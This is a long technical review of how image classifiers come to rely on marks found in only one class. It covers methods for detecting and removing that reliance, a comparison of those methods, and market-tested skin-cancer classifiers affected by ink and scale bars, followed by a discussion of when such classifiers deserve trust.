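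*SPELUNKA* (2026) uses one model to caption each picture and another to extract the objects, descriptions and settings that the caption mentions, such as a smartphone or a brick wall. It records which picture contains what in a large table, then tests each entry for an association with the target in the model under study. This can reveal a cue that nobody would have guessed, but only if the captions mention it. A caption might plausibly mention Chinese characters across the middle of a carton, but is much less likely to mention compression traces or a slightly blurred background.

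In *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (2025), a person describes in writing what the classifier should use for each class, and a large vision-language model flags heatmaps that do not fit the description. To save computation, the method checks only the training images on which the classifier is most confident, because shortcuts are expected to be easier to learn than core features. This is a sensible approach, since most pictures lack the mark.

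Inspecting the classifier's most confident pictures may not reveal its reliance on a mark if the marked pictures are hard to classify. In the penalised logistic regression, a mark at 20% coverage multiplies the odds by 5.1. If the rest of the picture is uninformative, this raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.84, still below that of an unmarked picture whose core features give 0.95. The classifier would rely heavily on the mark for these hard pictures, but they would not be among the most confident.

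It is still uncertain how well any of these tools would find a class-specific mark that nobody suspected. A convincing trial would plant such a mark, confirm by insertion that the network relies on it, and count how often the tool finds it without a hint. *UNMASK*, by Ravuru and Srivastava, comes close to this standard with text classifiers. A language model sees sentences without their labels and writes candidate patterns as short programs, which the researchers run on the whole collection. Edits to the sentences then show which patterns the classifier depends on. The tool rediscovered two well-known biases, towards overlapping words and towards negation, and on a sentiment task it found no pattern that the classifier depended on.

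Both of those biases were already well known, so the language model's training data may have included descriptions of them. The tool would also have a problem with artifacts that occur in only one class. Before it edits any sentences, it checks whether the classifier outputs the suspect label too often on examples that contain the pattern but belong to another class, and for these artifacts there are no such examples.

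## Trials of methods that remove the reliance

When an insertion test shows that a classifier relies on a mark, its developers can try to remove that reliance. Some of the best-known methods can't do this for a mark found in only one class, because they need images of other classes that contain the mark, and the dataset has none.

### Rebalancing the groups

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) trains a network to do well on the group where it performs worst. It computes the loss separately for each group, gives more weight to groups whose loss has been high, and adjusts the network to reduce the weighted sum. A strong penalty on large network weights keeps the network from memorising a small group. In the worked example with classes A and B, the sum has terms for marked As, unmarked As and unmarked Bs, but none for marked Bs, so the network can output A for every marked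 B without increasing this loss.

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) assumes that the network has learned the core features and that only its last layer gives the mark too much weight. It retrains the last layer on a small set with equally many images from each group. The smallest group limits the size of the others, so if there are no marked Bs, the set is empty. Balancing only the other three groups would strengthen the link between the mark and A. With equal numbers of marked As, unmarked As and unmarked Bs, the mark's coverage of A rises from 20% to 50%, and its exclusivity stays at 100%.

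### Deleting the mark or adding it everywhere

The simplest remedy that does not need marked images from the other class is to delete the marked images and retrain. Anders and colleagues object that the deleted images also contain useful features, and that retraining a large network can take a lot of computation. In the skin collection, deletion would remove 46% of the benign photographs. It also means training the network without any examples of the mark. Nauta and colleagues trained a skin classifier on photographs with the patches painted out, and it still missed many cancers when a patch appeared beside them.

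Anders and colleagues propose augmentative class artifact compensation (A-ClArC), which adds the mark to images of all classes and continues training. The mark then carries little or no information about the class. In the logistic regression from the theory section, the newly marked images of class B add the opposing term that stops the mark's weight from growing.

Developers can cut a watermark out of one picture and blend it into others. A shop mannequin's head looks different in every picture, so there is no single copy to paste. For such artifacts, the researchers need a concept vector to add the artifact to the network's internal activations.

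### Projecting the mark out

Let x be the list of activations an image produces in some layer of the network. A concept vector v is a direction of length 1 that separates the activations of marked images from those of unmarked ones. (The theory section used v for the mark's weight.) Anders and colleagues train a linear classifier to tell marked from unmarked images of the same class and use its weights as v. If they compared marked As with unmarked Bs, v would also reflect the difference between the classes.

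Projective class artifact compensation (P-ClArC) inserts one fixed calculation after that layer:

h(x) = (I − vvᵀ)x + vvᵀz.

Here I is the identity matrix, vvᵀx is the part of x along v, and z is the average of the unmarked images. The formula replaces the part of x along v with the corresponding part of z and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. The later layers therefore receive the same amount of the mark from every image, and the method needs no further training.

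A-ClArC can use the same formula with z set to the average of the marked images. Every image then seems to carry the mark, so the network has to be trained further, or it will tend to output the marked class for every image.

In an example from the theory section, the core weight was 1 and the mark's weight was 0.8, so a marked B with a core signal of −0.5 scored +0.3, which is wrong. Its activations, written as (core, mark), are (−0.5, 1). With v = (0, 1) and z = (1, 0), the projection changes them to (−0.5, 0), and the score becomes −0.5, which is correct.

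This works because v is exactly the direction in which the mark shifts the activations. In practice, developers have to estimate v. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) argue in *From Hope to Safety* that the weights of a linear classifier are often a poor estimate. The direction that best separates two groups does not always point from one to the other. Suppose the mark raises one activation and leaves another alone, but both rise and fall together from picture to picture. A good classifier subtracts the second from the first to cancel the shared variation, so its weights point along (1, −1), while the mark shifts activations along (1, 0). Removing the component along (1, −1) removes only half of the mark's effect on the first activation and introduces an effect on the second.

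Dreyer and colleagues use the covariance between a network's activations and the presence of a mark to estimate the direction in which the mark shifts the activations. For a mark that is either present or absent, this covariance has the same direction as the difference between the average activations of marked and unmarked images. To test the estimate, they added marks to images and measured how the activations changed. In a VGG-16 network, the covariance vector had a cosine similarity of over 0.90 with the average change (1 would be the same direction). Vectors from linear classifiers and other regression methods scored below 0.60.

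A weakness of using the difference between averages is that it includes anything else that distinguishes the marked images. In the theory example, the marked As were hard to classify, with activations of (0.2, 1), while unmarked As had (1, 0). The difference is (−0.8, 1). Moving along this direction changes the score by −0.8 × 1 + 1 × 0.8 = 0, so projecting it out changes no score, and the marked B is still misclassified. This problem doesn't appear in tests where the experimenter plants marks on randomly chosen images, because the marked images are then about as hard to classify as the others.

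### Penalties on sensitivity

An explanation penalty, applied during training, discourages the network from using the mark. Developers outline the mark in each affected image and add a loss term that grows when a heatmap gives weight to the outlined pixels. Ross and colleagues use the gradient as the heatmap, so the extra term is a constant λ times the sum of the squared gradients at those pixels. Rieger and colleagues use a different method to attribute the prediction to parts of the image.

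In logistic regression, the gradient of the score with respect to the mark is the mark's weight, so a penalty on that gradient shrinks this weight and does not constrain the others. In the theory section's model, with a weight penalty of strength 0.01, a mark at 20% coverage multiplied the odds of class A by 5.1 when the rest of the picture was uninformative. Raising the strength to 1 for the mark's weight alone reduced the factor to 1.05.

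A deep network is harder to control in this way. Anders and colleagues cite evidence that a network can be manipulated to give arbitrary heatmaps while its predictions stay the same. Reducing a mark's weight in the heatmap therefore doesn't guarantee that the network has stopped using the mark.

Dreyer and colleagues apply the same idea to a concept vector in Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC). Their extra term is

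(∇f(x) · v)²,

where ∇f(x) is the gradient of the network's output with respect to the activations x. The term is zero when a small step along v does not change the output. Developers don't have to outline anything, so the method can also handle marks that affect the whole picture, such as a change in brightness. They keep the layers up to x fixed during this training, because otherwise v might no longer represent the mark.

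### Counterfactual images judged by an expert

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) creates the missing images with the help of an expert:

1. Developers train an image generator on the available data.
2. The generator changes each image as little as possible until the classifier changes its answer.
3. An expert says which class the new picture shows. If it is still the original class, the classifier changed its answer for a wrong reason.
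4. Developers add these pictures to the dataset under their original label, discard the others, and continue training the classifier.

If the generator adds a watermark to an unmarked B so that the classifier labels it an A, the expert will still label it a B. The picture then belongs to the group of watermarked Bs, which had no images before.

The methods differ in what developers have to supply:

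| Method | What developers must supply | Usable if no B has the mark? |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Group labels for all training and validation images | No |
| DFR | A balanced set with images from every group | No |
| Deletion | A list of marked images, and enough unmarked ones | Yes |
| A-ClArC | A copy of the mark or a concept vector | Yes |
| P-ClArC | A concept vector | Yes |
| RR-ClArC | A concept vector | Yes |
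| Explanation penalty | An outline of the mark in each marked image | Yes |
| CFKD | An image generator and an expert | Yes |

Estimating a concept vector as described above requires both marked and unmarked images from at least one class. If every A has the mark and no B does, developers can't separate the mark from the class. Delzer and Bender point out that CFKD can still be used in this case, and cite an earlier trial in which it reduced the bias.

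### Tinted digits, ImageNet and skin

Anders and colleagues tried A-ClArC on the digit networks described earlier, some of which had fallen to about 10% accuracy when every test image was tinted. They continued training each network on data in which 20% of the images of every digit had the same tint. The corrected networks all scored nearly as well with every test image tinted as on the realistic test set, where accuracy was about 99%. The conditions were ideal because the researchers could reproduce the tint exactly and had plenty of images of every digit.

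On ImageNet, the comparison network was the VGG-16 from the audits, which had extra training on unmodified pictures. For each artifact, the researchers gave a copy of the original network the same extra training, but pasted the artifact into some of the pictures. With the cutting pattern from "jigsaw puzzle" in every validation picture, the comparison network's accuracy collapsed, while the corrected network reached about 50%. The corrected networks also did clearly better than the comparison network with the Chinese characters from "carton", and slightly better with the mannequin head from "stole".

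The correction made little or no difference for the garbage-truck watermark, the Alibaba watermark on "carton" and the rounded corners on "stole", where there was little reliance to remove. Accuracy on unmodified pictures did not visibly fall for any artifact.

When the researchers added the artifacts as concept vectors instead of pixels, the corrected networks again did much better. In the best layer, they classified pictures with the added vector almost as well as clean ones. But training and testing used the same vector, so this result shows only that the networks learned to ignore it. To check that the vector represented the artifact, the researchers compared heatmaps from before and after correction. After correction, the networks relied less on the jigsaw pattern, the grey border of the mountain-bike pictures and the mannequin head. For a coloured pattern on ocarinas, the correction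 did not remove the relevance from the whole pattern.

The tests of P-ClArC have the same limitation. At one intermediate layer, adding the "stole" vector to pictures of other classes cut the average score of the correct class from 0.91 to 0.48 and raised the score for "stole" from 0.11 to 0.53. (The researchers scaled each picture's scores so that the largest had a size of 1.) After projection, the averages were 0.87 and 0.11. Much of this recovery was guaranteed, because the formula cancels anything added along v, whatever v represents. A more informative result is that projection never changed the average scores on clean pictures by more than 0.03.

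The tinted digits allowed a fairer test because the researchers could tint the images themselves. P-ClArC improved accuracy on tinted digits, though the gains varied a lot. Projecting out a random direction instead made accuracy much worse, so the improvement depended on using the estimated direction.

In the skin photographs, projection at a late layer moved the heatmaps from the coloured patches to the moles. Adding the patch vector lowered the average probability of the correct class from 0.97 to 0.11, and projection restored almost all of it, but this is the same circular test. Pasting real patches beside cancers, as Nauta and colleagues did, would have given better evidence.

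In the class "stole", the rounded corners always appear with the same blue stole, so no comparison within the class can separate the corners from the garment. A concept vector meant to represent the corners can therefore represent the stole instead. Projection at an early layer removed the relevance of the corners, but projection at a late layer mainly removed the relevance of the stole.

A vector estimated in one class may also fail in another. Anders and colleagues tried to stop a network that classified faces as male or female from using shirt collars, which were common in the male pictures and rare in the female ones. They estimated the vector from male pictures only. Projection reduced the relevance of collars in male pictures but often failed to do so in female pictures, and in one female example the collar's relevance increased. Any mark found in only one class carries this risk, because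 all the marked examples come from that class and the correction has to work in the others.

### Why a successful correction can lower the measured accuracy

A class-specific mark helps the network classify ordinary test images, so a correction that removes the reliance on the mark should lower the measured accuracy. In the worked example, a correction that made the network treat marked images like unmarked ones would lower accuracy by one percentage point on held-out images and raise it by eight in use. A developer who looked only at the held-out score might reject the correction.

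Suppose the two classes are equally large, the mark has coverage c, and the original network classified every marked image correctly. If the corrected network gets a share r of the marked images right, its held-out accuracy falls by (c/2)(1 − r). With c = 20% and r = 90%, the fall is one percentage point. At full coverage and the same r, it would be five. A fall much larger than the formula gives suggests that the correction has also damaged core features.

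Anders and colleagues expected such losses and noted that they are hard to distinguish from the effects of confusing the network. They therefore tested each network twice, once without adding the artifact and once with it in every picture. If a correction works, accuracy on the second test rises a lot, while accuracy on the first stays about the same or falls slightly.

The correction for shirt collars lowered overall accuracy. At a late layer, it corrected 8.4% of the errors on male faces and 3.1% of those on female faces, but it made 0.4% and 0.9% of the correct answers wrong, respectively. Because the network had been right 94% of the time, the new errors outnumbered the corrected ones. Some of the lost answers may have been right only because of a collar, but others may be unintended damage, since the vector also seemed to include uncovered ears.

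P-ClArC without further training is especially likely to lower the score, because the network cannot learn other features to replace the mark. Anders and colleagues suggest that its main benefit is a fairer estimate of how well the network performs without the artifact.

### RR-ClArC on planted marks

Dreyer and colleagues tested RR-ClArC on three marks, each planted in one class: a message hidden in the lowest bits of skin photographs, extra brightness in hand X-rays, and a timestamp on ImageNet pictures. A fourth dataset, of celebrity photographs, had a natural shortcut because people with visible collars were rarely blond. The researchers trained each network for ten more passes with each correction and compared the heatmaps.

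The penalty on outlined pixels reduced the relevance of the timestamp and the collars. It tended to fail for the hidden message and the brightness. These marks affect every pixel, so the outline covers the whole picture and the penalty cannot direct the network towards any other part. The heatmaps moved to arbitrary features instead. RR-ClArC reduced the relevance of the marks most reliably across the four datasets. In Delzer and Bender's summary, it outperformed A-ClArC and P-ClArC in most cases.

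### The 2026 comparison

The researchers who propose a correction usually choose the datasets for its first tests. Delzer and Bender compared five methods on the same networks, with few images and a strong spurious correlation. They used five datasets:

- **Squares:** a small square is dark or bright, and the brightness of the background is the irrelevant feature.
- **Smiling:** people in celebrity photographs smile or do not, and a watermark is faint or bold.
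- **Blond:** celebrities are blond or not, and the irrelevant feature is their gender.
- **Camelyon17:** microscope images show healthy tissue or breast-cancer metastases, and the colour depends on the hospital.
- **Follicles:** ovarian follicles are at an early or a later stage of growth, and their size is the irrelevant feature.

Every dataset except Follicles, which was used unchanged, came in two versions of 1,000 images each. In the asymmetric version, the irrelevant feature appears in 50% of one class and 2% of the other. It therefore has 50% coverage of the first class and 96% exclusivity, which makes it close to a class-specific artifact. The rare group, images from the second class that have the feature, contains 8 images for training and 2 for validation. In the symmetric version, the feature appears in 2% of one class and 98% of the other, so there are two rare groups of this size.

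The researchers trained one ResNet-18 per dataset from random starting weights and applied each correction to that network. The table gives the average accuracy over the four groups, followed by the accuracy on the worst group, both in percent. All methods except CFKD received the true group labels.

| Dataset | Before | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
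| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
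| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |

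CFKD had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine datasets. Across all nine, this measure averaged 64.7% before correction, 68.8% with DFR, 71.3% with Group DRO, 75.2% with P-ClArC, 78.9% with RR-ClArC and 84.1% with CFKD. CFKD's lead was smaller in worst-group accuracy, where it came first on four datasets and RR-ClArC on three. Even after the best correction, a classifier could remain much less accurate on a rare group than on average. On symmetric Smiling, for example, CFKD reached an average group accuracy of 79.6% but only 51.2% on the worst group.

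### The failure on asymmetric Camelyon17

Neither CFKD nor RR-ClArC improved the average group accuracy on asymmetric Camelyon17. RR-ClArC raised accuracy in the worst group from 42.1% to 54.9%, but the mean of the other three groups fell from 86.5% to 81.8%. CFKD did the opposite of what a correction should do, lowering the worst group to 36.2% and raising the mean of the other three to 88.5%. Although Group DRO had a lower mean than either method over the nine datasets, it raised the worst group here to 75.6%.

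Delzer and Bender could not find out why CFKD failed. Poor counterfactual images are a plausible cause, but the images looked realistic to the researchers, who could not judge the tissue as a pathologist would. A developer in the same position would not know which settings to change. Without marked test images from both classes, the developer might not notice the failure.

### Group labels and model selection

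In practice, someone has to identify which images have the irrelevant feature. Delzer and Bender repeated the tests with labels from SpRAy, which groups similar heatmaps. SpRAy produced no usable labels for asymmetric Smiling or either version of Blond. For symmetric Camelyon17, it produced labels for only one of the two classes, which was not enough to run the methods. The labels for Squares were almost perfect. On symmetric Smiling, only 20% of the images that SpRAy assigned to one of the rare groups belonged there.

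These labels also took a lot of manual work. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable groups, so the researchers drew the clusters by hand on two-dimensional maps of the heatmaps. Unlike most developers, they knew what they were looking for. On Camelyon17, SpRAy sometimes grouped pictures by a black bar across the image instead of by colour, which was what the researchers were looking for. The bar was an accidental class-specific artifact that appeared in a few pictures from one hospital and, in this sample, in only one class.

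With SpRAy's labels, the corrections usually worked less well. On Follicles, RR-ClArC dropped from 79.8% to 68.8%, and on asymmetric Camelyon17, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy dropped from 75.6% to 38.6%. Both results were worse than the uncorrected network's. A few results improved, including RR-ClArC's average on symmetric Squares, which rose from 79.6% to 86.8%. The two sets of labels were nearly identical in that case, which suggests that chance had a strong influence.

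Much of this influence came from choosing between versions of a corrected network. With two validation images in the rare group, a single image changes the average group accuracy by 12.5 percentage points. A network that classifies only 40% of the rare group correctly has a 16% chance of getting both images right, so a search over many settings can easily select a bad network. On asymmetric Blond, P-ClArC did better on the validation images with a projection after the first layer, but better on the test images with one after the sixth. RR-ClArC has more settings to choose and was very sensitive to them, so there were more chances to choose badly.

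### How fair the comparison was

Bender introduced CFKD with other colleagues in 2023, and he and Delzer co-authored a later paper on it. This does not make their results wrong, but researchers who did not help develop CFKD still need to test it.

CFKD also used information unavailable to the other methods. The "expert" was a second network, trained on a version of the data with the same number of images in every group. It judged about 4,000 generated pictures per dataset, four for each of the 1,000 training and validation images. CFKD also used these judgements to help choose the final network, so it did not depend on the two validation images. A human expert could supply the same judgements, but making 4,000 of them may take longer than labelling the original 1,000 images by group.

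The conditions were also unfavourable for DFR and Group DRO. DFR's developers recommend retraining the last layer on images that the network has not seen. Delzer and Bender instead used training images, so that all methods had the same data, and used only 32 of them on every dataset except Follicles. The network had usually memorised these images already, so there was almost no error to learn from. On Follicles, where DFR had 372 images and the network initially classified only 81.6% of them correctly, DFR raised the average group accuracy by ten percentage points. Group DRO normally trains a network from scratch, but here it had to correct one that already fitted the training images.

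The study used only one network per dataset, so it can't show how much the ranking would vary between random starts. It is still useful evidence that corrections can work with very few images from the rare group. For a strictly class-specific mark, that group would have no images. Developers then couldn't use DFR or Group DRO, or use group accuracy to choose between versions of P-ClArC and RR-ClArC. They could create the missing validation images by pasting the mark into images of the other class, if they can copy it convincingly.

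### When the mark is a valid feature of another class

Projection removes a direction for all classes, although a feature that is irrelevant to one class may be essential to another. Suppose a classifier relies on the striped poles of hurdles to recognise horses. Projecting out a vector for stripes will stop it from reacting to the poles, but it may also have trouble recognising zebras. Delzer and Bender raise this objection to P-ClArC, and add that classification can get worse even for images without the artifact if the artifact's direction overlaps with those of core features.

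RR-ClArC partly solves this problem by letting developers apply the penalty to the score of only one class. For example, they could make the horse score insensitive to stripes without penalizing the zebra score. Dreyer and colleagues designed this option for features that other classes use harmlessly. The 2026 comparison could not test whether it helps, because all the datasets had two classes and the irrelevant feature affected both.

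Reactive correction (R-ClArC), which Bareeva and colleagues proposed in 2024, addresses the problem more directly. It applies the projection only to certain images, for example when the network outputs "horse" or when a detector finds the artifact. An image that the network classifies as a zebra would then keep its stripe information. Delzer and Bender left this method out because it was too recent when they designed their study.

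Reactive correction does less damage to other images, but it relies on a detector to decide correctly whether an image contains the mark. If the detector misses the poles, the network can still report a horse on a course that has none. If it mistakes a zebra's stripes for poles, the correction stops the network from using the stripes. When a mark is found in only one class, the detector also has to learn the mark from images of that class and then recognise it in other classes. The vector for shirt collars failed at this.

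## Classifiers in use: what the evidence says about trusting them

Nearly all the classifiers described so far come from researchers' own experiments, so the researchers could inspect or change the training images. A clinic that buys a classifier usually can't do either. But anyone with access to the product can photograph the same thing with and without a suspected mark and compare the scores. Dermatologists have done this with products on the European market.

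### Surgical ink beside moles

Doctors often mark a lesion with gentian violet, a purple-blue ink, before cutting it out. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), Winkler, Fink and colleagues tested how this ink affects a melanoma classifier approved in Europe as a medical device. It had been trained on more than 120,000 magnified skin photographs. The researchers photographed 130 lesions (107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas) with and without ink on the skin. They also cropped the pictures closely around the lesion, which removed the ink.

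| Pictures | Melanomas recognised (sensitivity) | Moles recognised as harmless (specificity) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 95.7% | 84.1% | 0.969 |
| With ink | 100% | 45.8% | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 100% | 97.2% | 0.993 |

Of the 107 moles, 17 caused false alarms without ink, 58 with ink, and 3 after cropping, so the ink changed the answer for at least 41. This test is stronger than most insertion tests because the ink was real and had no unnatural edges.

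The network did better on cropped pictures than on uncropped pictures without ink. Either something else around the lesions was also raising the scores, or the network does better when the lesion fills more of the picture. The effect of the ink is therefore the drop from 84.1% without ink to 45.8% with it, not the larger difference between inked and cropped pictures.

The AUC fell by less than 0.05 while specificity almost halved, because the ink raised the scores of both moles and melanomas. Most melanomas still scored higher than most moles, but many moles now scored above the fixed threshold for an alarm. A higher threshold would solve much of the problem if every picture had ink, but it wouldn't work in a clinic where only some do, because no single threshold suits pictures with and without ink.

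The researchers suggest that ink may have been more common in the melanoma pictures used for training. This is plausible, but ink is unlikely to be strictly class-specific, since doctors also remove many lesions that turn out to be harmless. The network could also be reacting partly to an unfamiliar colour. A comparison network trained on pictures without ink would help to separate these two explanations, as one did for the coloured patches.

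### Scale bars, dark corners and ordinary variation

Later tests from Heidelberg used Moleanalyzer-Pro, a classifier sold by the German company FotoFinder. Some skin cameras print a scale bar on the picture. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) digitally added six different scale bars to pictures of 130 lesions, again 107 moles and 23 melanomas.

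Without a bar, specificity was 87.9%. Two of the bars did not significantly change it, but the other four lowered it to between 0% and 43.9%. With the worst bar, the network classified all 107 moles as malignant, yet it still missed at least one melanoma, since sensitivity never rose above 95.7%. Two bars also reduced the AUC, to 0.520 and 0.848. An AUC of 0.520 is close to chance, so changing the threshold would not have helped with that bar.

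All six bars serve the same purpose, so the differences must come from their design or position. A manufacturer that tests its classifier with one company's camera could therefore miss a serious problem with another's.

Dark corners, which appear when the round edge of the instrument is visible in the picture, had a smaller effect. Sies, Winkler and colleagues (2021), in *Dark corner artefact and diagnostic performance of a market-approved neural network*, added small, medium or large dark corners to pictures of 60 malignant and 173 benign lesions. Only the large ones made a clear difference, raising the number of false alarms from 6 to 21 and so lowering specificity from 96.5% to 87.9%. The AUC did not change.

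Photographs of the same lesion also differ in ordinary ways. In a conference poster, *Robustness of a neural network approved for skin cancer diagnosis*, Zimmermann, Winkler and colleagues took 2,744 pictures of 385 lesions, varying only the zoom and rotation or repeating the shot. Moleanalyzer-Pro's predicted class changed in 7.5% of cases. In the ink study, it changed for at least 38% of the moles. The two studies used different lesions and measures, but the gap is wide enough that ordinary variation is unlikely to explain the ink's effect.

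Ink, scale bars and dark corners all caused false alarms, and none significantly reduced the share of melanomas that the network found. These tests did not include a mark that can make a classifier miss a cancer, such as the coloured patch in the ISIC Archive.

### Why errors in everyday use are hard to trace

These studies show what a product does when a mark is present, but not how many patients had an unnecessary biopsy because of one. Estimating that would require records of how often the mark appears in routine pictures and what happened to the patients, and such evidence from deployment is scarce. Doctors in the UK's National Health Service already use skin-cancer classifiers under human supervision. *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection* names a lack of independently assessed real-world data as one obstacle to using them unsupervised.

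A single error caused by a mark looks like any other error. The classifier in the ink study raised false alarms on 16% of moles without ink, so a doctor whose biopsy comes back benign has no particular reason to suspect the ink. To check, she would need a second picture of the same mole without ink, which she can't take because the biopsy removed the mole.

The overall false-alarm rate doesn't reveal much either. Suppose 10% of the moles photographed in a clinic have ink beside them, and the false-alarm rates with and without ink are the same as in the study. The clinic's overall rate would be about 20%, compared with 16% without ink. If the clinic has used ink since it bought the classifier, staff wouldn't see a rise, because the rate would have been about 20% from the start.

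Errors in the other direction take longer to emerge. When a classifier classifies a melanoma as harmless and the doctor agrees, nobody removes the lesion, and the mistake may not become apparent for months or years. A doctor who then rechecks the image and sees a patch still doesn't know how often patches appeared in each class of the training data. The manufacturer could check, but it may never learn of the case.

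### Using an artifact on purpose

In a backdoor attack, the attacker has to get altered images into the training data, but a class-specific artifact is already there and can serve as the trigger. Anyone who knows about it can add it to a picture or place it in front of the camera, without access to the training data or the model. Attackers can also learn which marks to try from published audits of public datasets. The attack can only push images toward the class that has the artifact. For example, adding a watermark found only on cartons might make a classifier label other things as cartons, but it can't hide a carton.

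Everyday objects can serve as triggers too. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) describes a way to search collections such as ImageNet for objects that often appear beside the things a classifier should recognise. Models trained on carefully relabelled pictures of such objects learned the backdoor and behaved like models trained on specially collected pictures. Because the pictures were relabelled, the result shows that suitable objects are easy to find in public photographs, but not that ordinary training turns them into triggers.

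In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) used 20 types of injected backdoor as a guide to search for similar weaknesses produced by ordinary training. They found 315 of these natural backdoors in 56 normally trained models from the internet, while scanners designed for injected backdoors found at most 65. They consider natural backdoors as dangerous as injected ones because an attacker can exploit both equally well. The 315 may not all be class-specific artifacts, since a model can also react to a pattern that no training image contains.

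*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows that, without assumptions about the structure of the data, it is impossible to screen a dataset for planted marks and leave the natural features alone. For example, suppose a website stamped 200 pictures of horses, or an attacker put the same stamp on the same 200 pictures. The files are identical in both cases, so any test that uses only the files must give the same result.

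"Rethinking Backdoor Attacks" proposes a detection method that has theoretical guarantees if the planted feature is the strongest one in the data. A mark on a fifth of one class may not be the strongest feature, so the method could miss it. Whether a mark was planted or arose by accident matters for judging if an attacker will try again, but it doesn't change what the network learns. In either case, developers can insert the mark into other images and check whether the predictions change.

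### Trust and warranted trust

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) treats trust in an AI system as trust that it will keep a specific "contract", which is something the user expects it to do. Trust is warranted if it is caused by the system's actual ability to keep that contract. One way to check is to ask whether the user's trust would change if the system lost that ability. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) similarly says that trust should be based on trustworthiness, so that users rely on a system neither too much nor too little.

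With this distinction, the case against trusting a classifier trained on a class-specific artifact can be set out in steps:

1. To trust a classifier with a task is to accept its answers without checking each one.
2. This trust is warranted only if it is caused by the classifier's ability to do the task.
3. People usually trust a classifier because of its accuracy on held-out images.
4. If a mark occurs in only one class of those images, the accuracy is the same whether or not the classifier fails on marked images of other classes.
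5. Marked images of other classes can occur in use.
6. Therefore, if the task includes such images, trust based only on held-out accuracy is not warranted.

The fourth step is the most secure, because it follows from the empty group. The third is a generalisation about people, and a buyer who has seen an insertion test is an exception. Whether the fifth holds depends on the mark and on where the classifier is used. Ink beside a harmless mole is routine, but a horse website's tag may never appear on a picture of a car unless somebody adds it.

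This conclusion concerns the grounds for trust, not the quality of the classifier. A network that ignores the mark can have the same held-out accuracy, and trusting it on that number alone would also be unwarranted, though harmless. To conclude that a particular classifier does not deserve trust, we also need evidence that it fails on the marked images. The ink study provides that evidence for one product and one mark. It gives no reason to distrust the same product on closely cropped pictures, where it made only three errors on 130 lesions.

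### If conditions stay the same

One objection is to the fifth step. If the mark never appears in other classes when the classifier is in use, relying on it does no harm and can raise accuracy, as in the worked example. A classifier with known weaknesses can also be useful overall. In 2023, the medical news site HCPLive reported on a prospective study in which dermatologists screened for melanoma significantly better with the help of a market-approved network than without it.

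This is a good reason not to discard a classifier just because it has a shortcut. But the objection holds only while conditions stay the same, and somebody has to check that they do. For a class-specific artifact, this means monitoring how many images of other classes carry the mark, which nobody can do without knowing that the mark matters. Whether ink or a scale bar appears in a picture depends on doctors' habits and on which camera a clinic buys, and the people who make these choices usually don't know that they affect the classifier's output.

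The objection therefore holds for a closed archive, where all the images already exist and a sample can be checked. It is much weaker for a clinic, and it fails where someone has a motive to add the mark.

### Context as evidence

A second objection is that a mark can carry real information. Doctors may be more likely to ink a lesion that worries them, in which case the ink is a sign of an expert's suspicion. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* similarly notes that doctors might have outlined the more suspicious-looking melanomas in its pictures. It also mentions that the close-up pictures made it hard to judge sun damage in the surrounding skin, which few people would call an artifact even though it is outside the lesion.

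The objection also affects how to interpret the ink study. The researchers inked every mole, so the ink carried no information about the diagnosis. In a clinic where doctors ink only suspicious lesions, a higher score for inked lesions would sometimes be appropriate. The study measured how strongly the classifier depends on ink, and the harm in a given clinic could be smaller than that dependence suggests.

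A doctor consults a classifier for a second opinion, but if the classifier responds to ink she put beside the lesion, it partly repeats her own. Suppose ink is four times as common beside melanomas as beside harmless moles, and the classifier multiplies its odds of melanoma by four when it detects ink. After examining and inking a lesion, the doctor puts the odds of melanoma at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. If she treats the classifier's response to the ink as independent evidence, she raises her estimate to even odds, or 50%, although she has learned nothing new.

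Context is legitimate evidence when it gives the user information she has not already taken into account and its link to the class holds where she works. Sun damage can meet both conditions. Ink gives no new information to the doctor who drew it, and a scale bar is linked to melanoma only through the way people collected the pictures.

### Cues that people cannot name

The third objection is that we trust people who can't fully explain their judgements. An experienced dermatologist may recognise a melanoma at a glance but be able to give only some of the reasons. People can also respond to cues without knowing it, or unknowingly give them, as von Osten did for his horse. If we shouldn't trust a judgement because it relies on a cue nobody has named, we should trust doctors less too.

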